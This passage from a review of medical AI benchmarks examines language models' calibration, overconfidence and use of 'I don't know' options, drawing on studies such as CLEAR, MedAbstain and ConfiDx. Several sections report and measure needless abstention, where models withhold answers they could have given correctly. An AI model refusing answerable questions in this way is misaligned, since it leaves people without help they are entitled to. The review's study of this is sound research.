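A model can have a low calibration error if it gives every patient about the same confidence and that confidence is close to the share of patients who have the condition. Sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, is an example. Llama's token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07, compared with 0.09 for a conventional classifier trained on the same records. A benchmark that reported only calibration error would have ranked the language model higher, even though it could barely distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

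The comparison favoured the classifier because it was trained on patients from this hospital, unlike the language models. The language models are also old, and they were given a list of numbers without the patient's history or symptoms. When the researchers trained a classifier on the language models' internal activity instead, it did nearly as well on sepsis as the one trained on the records. That internal activity apparently contained useful information about the patient that the models' percentages and answer probabilities didn't reflect.

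### Training a model to notice missing evidence

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfiDx, built from four open models with 70 billion parameters each. ConfiDx assesses whether a patient's notes contain enough evidence for a confident diagnosis, rather than producing a percentage. If the evidence is insufficient, it identifies what is missing.

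The team collected official diagnostic criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. AI agents marked the evidence for each diagnosis in real hospital notes, and the team hid part of the evidence in half of the notes. Experts checked that this had not changed the diagnosis. The models then learned to name the disease, explain the diagnosis, recognise uncertainty and explain the uncertainty.

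Before this training, the best of the four models scored 5.7% on recognising uncertainty. Afterwards they scored 59% to 66%. The measure must be stricter than labelling each note complete or incomplete, because half the notes were incomplete and random guessing would get about half of those labels right. The trained models averaged 47% on diseases they had not seen in training and 50% on notes from a second hospital, so some of the skill carried over.

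The team also gave 20 published case reports to GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received the correct diagnosis and its criteria, and only had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. These models were right 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 80% to 90% for ConfiDx. With 20 cases, the gap between 65% and 80% is three cases. Newer models might also do better.

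Training on incomplete notes looks promising, but ConfiDx uses a narrow definition of uncertainty. It treats a diagnosis as uncertain when the notes don't meet the official criteria, although a doctor may reasonably be confident without every criterion. Half the training notes were incomplete by design, so the model might raise too many false alarms in a clinic where fewer notes are incomplete. A yes-or-no flag also can't show whether the leading diagnosis has a 30% or an 80% chance of being right.

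### The script concordance test

Confidence should also change when new evidence arrives. The script concordance test, which medical schools have used for decades, measures this change. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains that the test-taker reads a vignette, a hypothesis and one new finding, then rates how much more or less likely the finding makes the hypothesis. The scale often runs from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

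For the woman with chest pain, the hypothesis could be a blood clot and the new finding a swollen calf. An old scar on her knee, by contrast, should not make a clot seem more or less likely. Suppose five of ten experts choose +2 for the swollen calf, four choose +1 and one chooses 0. Under the usual scoring, the most popular answer earns 1 point and the others earn points in proportion to how many experts chose them, so +1 earns 0.8 and 0 earns 0.2.

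This format still has a closed list and doesn't allow questions, but it gives partial credit and accepts that experts disagree.

McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark of this kind in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It has 750 questions from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased, according to the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*. The team tested ten models and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 senior doctors. PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores:

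| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Models matched or beat students on several of the sets but did worse than senior residents and senior doctors. McCoy and colleagues concluded that models were overconfident. The models chose the ends of the scale too often, especially those trained to reason, and rarely answered that a finding made no difference. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time.

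The usual scoring has a known flaw that bears on this result. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, found that answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. In the scores they reanalysed, someone who chose the midpoint on every question would have outscored most people who used the scale properly. They concluded that they could not recommend this scoring.

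A model that tends to answer +2 or −2 may therefore lose marks partly because of its answering style. The human groups faced the same questions, so the flaw doesn't explain the whole gap, but it makes the scores poor evidence of how much worse the models reason. The finding about irrelevant details depends less on the scoring.

A finding can also make a diagnosis much more likely without justifying high confidence in it. One that raises the chance of a rare disease from 1% to 10% deserves a +2, although the disease remains unlikely.

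Asking what effect a finding has may itself push models towards a change. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) used numerical risk estimates instead. Neutral evidence produced no change in 4,545 comparisons, and repeating known information changed the estimate only 3% of the time. The neutral statements may have been easier to recognise as irrelevant than McCoy and colleagues' distracting details. Still, the difference between the two results suggests that overreaction to irrelevant findings depends partly on how a test asks for the answer.

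### When the diagnosis isn't listed

Most of the calibration studies above used questions whose right answer was on the list, so they don't test for the kind of overconfidence in the earlier example, where restricting the options raised option A from 30% to 50%.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested what happens when the right option disappears. They gave models 500 MedMCQA questions, then replaced each right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that reply as correct:

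| Model | Stated confidence, original | Stated confidence, right option removed | ECE, original | ECE, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 69.1% | 0.040 | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.3% | 0.119 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 87.1% | 0.193 | 0.491 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% | 99.8% | 0.489 | 0.760 |

GPT-5 went from the best calibration in the table to the second worst. Its confidence fell by only 12 points, although it chose a wrong option 81% of the time.

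The marking was harsh, because the questions contained as much information as before, and picking the nearest option may have been reasonable. The confidence figures might also have represented the chance of matching the answer key. But if they represented the chance that the chosen answer was true, they should have fallen much further.

Recalibrating a model on ordinary exam questions can't teach it how often the right diagnosis is missing from the list, because those questions always include it. Conformal prediction, which produces a set of diagnoses designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, has the same problem. If 10% of patients have an unlisted disease, sets that contain the right diagnosis for 90% of the other patients would contain it for only 81% of patients overall. To measure the problem, a benchmark could remove the right diagnosis from the list in a known share of its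 cases and ask the model for the probability that none of the listed diagnoses is correct. Researchers could score that probability like any other.

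## Does an "I don't know" option make models more cautious?

Adding an "I don't know" option does not reliably make models more cautious. Most of the models tested rarely chose it, even when the right answer was missing from the options, and some chose it on questions they could have answered. Abstention rates also vary with the wording of the option and the rest of the prompt, so a high rate by itself isn't good evidence of caution.

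### When the right answer is missing

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) tested 17 models on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and JAMA Clinical Challenges. JAMA Clinical Challenges are real cases from a family of medical journals, each ending with "What would you do next?" and four choices. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The open models answered 1,200 questions from each dataset and the two OpenAI models answered 400.

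Each question came in two main forms. In one, the model saw the right answer and between one and three distractors (up to four for MedQA). In the other, the team replaced the right answer with an abstention option, such as "None of the Above", and kept the distractors. The models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. These are some of the results for the JAMA cases with three distractors:

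| Model | Right when the answer was listed | Chose "None of the Above" when it wasn't | Humility deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 |
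| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

Guo and colleagues define the "humility deficit" as a model's accuracy when the correct answer is listed minus its abstention rate when it is not. They conclude that the deficit grows with model size. It does in the Llama and Gemma families, but it barely changes in Qwen 3 and is smaller for GPT-5.2 than for the older GPT-4o. They also write that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but their table shows that it chose "None of the Above" more often than any other model on these cases.

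A small deficit can also result from poor accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B had almost none because it did no better than random guessing (25%) on both forms of the question. As a model learns more medicine, its accuracy rises and the deficit can widen even if the model also gets better at rejecting wrong answers, as Gemma 3 did.

Adding distractors made abstention rarer. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" in 83.8% of JAMA cases with one distractor and 50.7% with three, while its accuracy on the ordinary version fell only from 90.0% to 78.5%. Guo and colleagues see this as a growing aversion to abstaining, but a model must also reject more distractors before it can abstain. If GPT-5.2 rejected each distractor 83.8% of the time, independently of the others, it would reject all three 59% of the time, which would account for about three-quarters of the fall in abstention.

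As in Bedi and colleagues' test, some of the "wrong" choices may have been reasonable second-best answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look at how close each distractor was to the right answer.

A bigger gap in the design is that the abstention option appeared only when it was correct. A model that picked "None of the Above" whenever it was offered would have scored 100% on abstention. Llama 3.1 8B rejected all three distractors on 78.2% of MedQA questions but got only 62.1% right when the answer was listed. The test doesn't distinguish between skill at spotting wrong answers and a tendency to pick "None of the Above", either of which could explain this result.

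### "None of the Above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance"

Guo and colleagues then changed only the wording of the abstention option. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 abstained about 50% of the time with "None of the Above", 25% with "I don't know" and 20% with "I need assistance". Random choice would give an abstention rate of 25%. Average abstention rates across all models followed the same order in all three datasets.

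The researchers treat the three options as equivalent because each avoids a wrong choice, and they suspect that models abstain less when the wording gives them less authority. A simpler explanation is that the options mean different things. If the question about the woman with chest pain no longer listed viral pleurisy, a model that had recognised pleurisy could truthfully choose "None of the Above" but not "I don't know". So part of the drop from 50% to 25% may come from models that knew the answer but had no accurate way to express it.

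*SATA-BENCH* (2025) found a smaller difference in the same direction. Three small models answered select-all-that-apply questions by choosing one option at a time until they chose one that ended the process. The share of questions they got exactly right was 1 to 2 percentage points higher when the stopping option was "None of the above" than when it was "I don't know". With "I don't know", they tended to keep selecting options for too long. The same explanation applies here, since "I don't know" doesn't fit when a model has already found all the right options.

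Guo and colleagues tested how models handle uncertainty by offering both options at once, alongside three distractors. The prompt asked for "None of the Above" if the model could confidently rule out every answer and "I don't know" if it wasn't certain enough. On average, models chose "I don't know" on 8% of MedMCQA questions, 9% of MedQA questions and 5% of JAMA cases, and chose a distractor on 63%, 52% and 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. These results are stronger evidence of overconfidence than the wording comparison because the prompt explained what each option was for.

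Only four of the 17 models moved towards "I don't know" as one would expect. In some of the others, the share of wrong choices rose after the team added the option, which is the basis for the paper's warning that "I don't know" can make models less safe. For GPT-5.2, the share rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases, or about 12 questions out of 400, which could be noise. When the model reasoned step by step, wrong choices fell by 6 points on the JAMA cases but rose by 7 on MedQA.

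Four small models showed much larger changes when "I don't know" was added, and the direction depended on the prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, their wrong choices on MedQA and MedMCQA rose by 10 to 30 points, but without it they made fewer wrong choices.

### With and without a key fact

MedAbstain, the January 2026 benchmark from *Knowing When to Abstain*, keeps the right answer on the list. It has four versions of each question:

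1. The original question.
2. The original question with an added option to abstain.
3. The question without its most important fact.
4. The question without that fact and with the option to abstain.

GPT-4.1-mini chose which fact to remove. The questions came from MedQA and AMBOSS, a commercial bank of exam questions, and the models included several sizes of Qwen and Llama and four GPT models from 2024 and 2025. These are results for MedQA, without examples or step-by-step reasoning:

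| Model | Complete question: accuracy | With option: accuracy / abstained | Fact removed: accuracy | Fact removed, with option: accuracy / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.3% | 38.1% / 38.2% | 42.8% | 25.0% / 48.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 61.1% | 54.8% / 13.1% | 47.7% | 39.9% / 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 68.7% / 2.7% | 56.2% | 53.1% / 3.6% |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 67.0% / 1.3% | 54.5% | 51.6% / 3.3% |
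| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 80.0% / 0% | 69.1% | 65.1% / 0% |

When models couldn't abstain, removing the key fact lowered the accuracy of every model in the table by at least 11 points, so the fact usually mattered. But removing it raised abstention by only about 1 to 11 points in the four models that abstained at all. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 15 points, while its abstention rate rose by less than 1 point.

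Abstention also depended on the rest of the prompt. Adding four solved examples cut Qwen 2.5 7B's abstention rate on complete questions from 38.2% to 12.5%. The standard prompt also discouraged abstaining, since its instructions were that exactly one option was correct and that the model should make its best effort.

The zero abstention rates for GPT-4.1 may be unreliable. All four GPT models have a rate of exactly 0% in every condition, yet GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on complete questions fell from 54.0% to 41.0% when the team added an abstention option that it reportedly never chose, so some abstentions may have gone uncounted. Several GPT results from the step-by-step tests are also identical to four decimal places with and without the key fact, which looks like a copying error.

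The researchers had annotators judge 49 of the questions with a missing fact, and the annotators thought that a human expert would abstain on 38 of them (78%). The Qwen models under test abstained on 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the 11 that an expert could have answered. So 5 of the 7 abstentions (71%) were appropriate, slightly below the 78% expected from a model abstaining at random. The researchers conclude from the 71% that the models rarely abstained unnecessarily. Seven abstentions are far too few to show whether the models were abstaining on the right questions, and they provide no evidence that they were.

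### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The MedAbstain team concludes that an abstention option makes models more uncertain and abstention safer, while Guo and colleagues warn that "I don't know" can increase wrong choices. These results can both be true, because the studies measured different things:

| | *Knowing When to Abstain* | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Was the right answer listed? | Always | Never, when the model could abstain |
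| What did the team add? | One abstention option | "I don't know", next to "None of the Above" |
| What did it measure? | Size of the prediction set | Which option the model chose |
| What happened? | The sets usually grew | Wrong choices rose in some models and fell in others |

MedAbstain measures uncertainty by the average size of a model's prediction sets, which are the options that conformal prediction keeps as plausible. Adding an option can by itself enlarge these sets. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step about MedQA, its sets contained all five options before the extra one was added and all six afterwards, although the model had not become more uncertain about the patient.

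An abstention option can also enlarge the set by taking probability from the other options. In the earlier example of the woman with chest pain, the probabilities were 50% for pleurisy, 28% for a clot, 12% for pneumonia and 10% for a strained muscle. If an abstention option took 20% of the probability and the others shrank in proportion, they would fall to 40%, 22.4%, 9.6% and 8%, and the model would still rank the four diagnoses in the same order. But if right answers have lower probabilities throughout the calibration set, the method has to accept options with lower probabilities to reach its target, which can let in more wrong ones.

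A larger set doesn't mean that the model will abstain, either. GPT-4.1's average set grew from 1.94 to 2.05 options on MedQA while its reported abstention rate stayed at zero. Any use of the new option counts as an increase in abstention, because the models couldn't choose it before. To show that abstention became safer, the team would have to demonstrate that the models withheld mostly wrong answers.

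So MedAbstain is weak evidence that the option makes models more cautious, and CLEAR is weak evidence that it makes leading models less cautious. The best-supported finding in both studies is that most models seldom abstained when they should have.

### Asking again without the option

Models can also abstain on questions they are able to answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this, mainly on true-or-false logic questions, in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. The current version of the paper uses three small, fast models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Every question in the main test had a definite answer, but when "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their average accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

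The researchers then took the questions on which a model had chosen "Unknown", removed that option and asked again. The models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so if a model knows the answer to a share *α* of these questions and guesses on the rest:

> 0.66 = *α* + (1 − *α*)/2, so *α* = 0.32

By this estimate, the model could have worked out the answer in about a third of the cases where it abstained. In the rest, it would only have been guessing, so abstaining was sensible.

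The lower accuracy also makes the option look worse than it was. On the harder of the two logic datasets, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 78.4% of questions right without "Unknown" and 53.0% with it. But with the option, it abstained on 42.4% of questions and got 92% of the rest right. The option therefore eliminated most of its wrong answers, along with many correct ones.

Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. Replacing it with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described choosing "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues argue that models have learned to imitate abstention on the surface. But the other two options were "True" and "False", so the models may instead have inferred that the third was for uncertainty.

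This doesn't contradict the wording effect in CLEAR. "Unknown", "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" mean roughly the same thing, but "None of the Above" means something different.

"Unknown" can also be a real answer in logic, meaning that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Both datasets originally included questions with that answer. When the researchers prompted the models to explain why they had chosen "Unknown", the explanations cited the question rather than the model's own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Some of these "abstentions" may therefore have been logical mistakes. The models did distinguish between questions to some extent, choosing "Unknown" on 85.1% of those where it was correct.

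The effect almost disappeared on medical questions. When "Unknown" was added as a fifth option to 500 MedQA questions, the three models chose it 0.6%, 2.5% and 1.0% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Needless abstention therefore seems to be a minor problem for recent models on ordinary exam questions, at least when they haven't been trained or prompted to be especially careful.

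### The cost of needless abstention

Qwen 2.5 7B often withheld answers that would have been right (needless abstention) on the complete MedQA questions. When it could abstain, its right answers fell from 54.3% to 38.1% of all questions and its wrong answers from 45.7% to 23.7%. Per 100 questions, it gave 22 fewer wrong answers and 16 fewer right ones. Its selective accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer, was 61.6%, only 7 points higher than its accuracy when it answered everything.

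It isn't always obvious which abstentions are needless. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from MedMCQA, in which a model trained to abstain was asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. The monitor is a label with a square inside a circle, and the square darkens with exposure to heat. The model chose "I Don't Know", although the options included the keyed answer, that the circle is darker than the square. The paper presents this as a success because the question lacks context. That complaint is fair, since the question doesn't ask whether the vial is still usable, but the abstention would count as a failure if scored against the answer key.

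An invented example shows what is at stake in a clinic. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model sees 100 patients. It is 96% confident in its diagnosis for 50 of them, 80% confident for 30 and 40% confident for 20. The clinic can let it answer every time, or only above a chosen level of confidence:

| | Always answers | Answers at 60% or more | Answers at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 50% |
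| Right answers | 80 | 72 | 48 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Selective accuracy | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Needless abstentions | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Missed diagnoses if nobody follows up | 20 | 28 | 52 |
| Missed diagnoses if a doctor sees the withheld cases | 20 | 10 | 7 |

(The last row assumes that the doctor gets 90% of the withheld cases right.)

The 90% threshold has the highest selective accuracy, but if patients without an answer go home, it leads to more than twice as many missed diagnoses as letting the model guess. With a doctor as backup, it prevents three more missed diagnoses than the 60% threshold but requires 30 more appointments. This benefit depends on the doctor doing better than the model on the cases the model leaves unanswered. If the doctor were right on fewer than 80% of the middle group, raising the threshold from 60% to 90% would add missed diagnoses.

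Models are harder to compare when they abstain at different rates. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers. They propose comparing the models at the same coverage, by keeping only the second model's most confident answers, up to 5% of the questions.

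Their October 2026 study used this method to test whether it is better to train a model to abstain or to withhold its least confident answers afterwards. On three sets of factual questions, none of them medical, the trained models made fewer errors when answering the same share of questions. But most of the advantage came from better answers. With a good measure of confidence, the two approaches were almost equally good at choosing which answers to withhold. With either approach, about 84% of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

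Withholding answers afterwards also lets a clinic change the threshold without retraining the model, which is a practical advantage. An "I don't know" option in the prompt doesn't give the clinic that control, and the studies above suggest that its effect is hard to predict.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, with the same abstention options on each. A model that always abstained would get full marks for abstention on CLEAR, while a test with only answerable questions would reward a model that never abstained. To get both kinds of question, researchers could pair complete and incomplete versions of each case, as suggested earlier, and add versions with the right answer missing from the list. Scoring each version separately would show whether the model abstains more when it should.

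"None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need more information" are right in different circumstances, so the prompt should explain when to use each one. The team should also repeat the test with other wordings and with the options in a different order. If a model abstains on half the unanswerable questions with one wording and a fifth with another, reporting only one of those figures would be misleading.

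The prompt should also state the penalty for each kind of error. Otherwise, it is unclear whether a risky answer is better than none. In the clinic example, suppose the penalty is 10 points for a wrong diagnosis and 1 for a referral. The total penalty is 200 if the model always answers, 100 with the 60% threshold and 70 with the 90% threshold. If referrals are scarce and the penalty for each is 4 points, the totals are 200, 160 and 220, and the 60% threshold becomes the best.

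*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option, penalises any remaining choice and scores abstention as zero. It also reports abstention separately for questions that the model had consistently answered correctly before the change. This helps to distinguish a model that fails to reject wrong options from one that never knew the answer.

Finally, the results should show whether models abstain on the questions they would otherwise get wrong. Philipp and colleagues argue that an LLM judge's abstention rate alone doesn't establish that the judge passes its likely mistakes to a physician. They call for plotting the error rate at every level of coverage and measuring how much the physician's review helps. MetaMedQA comes closer than CLEAR or MedAbstain to the mix of questions described here, but its single accuracy score counts a needless "I don't know" and a dangerous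 wrong diagnosis as the same error.
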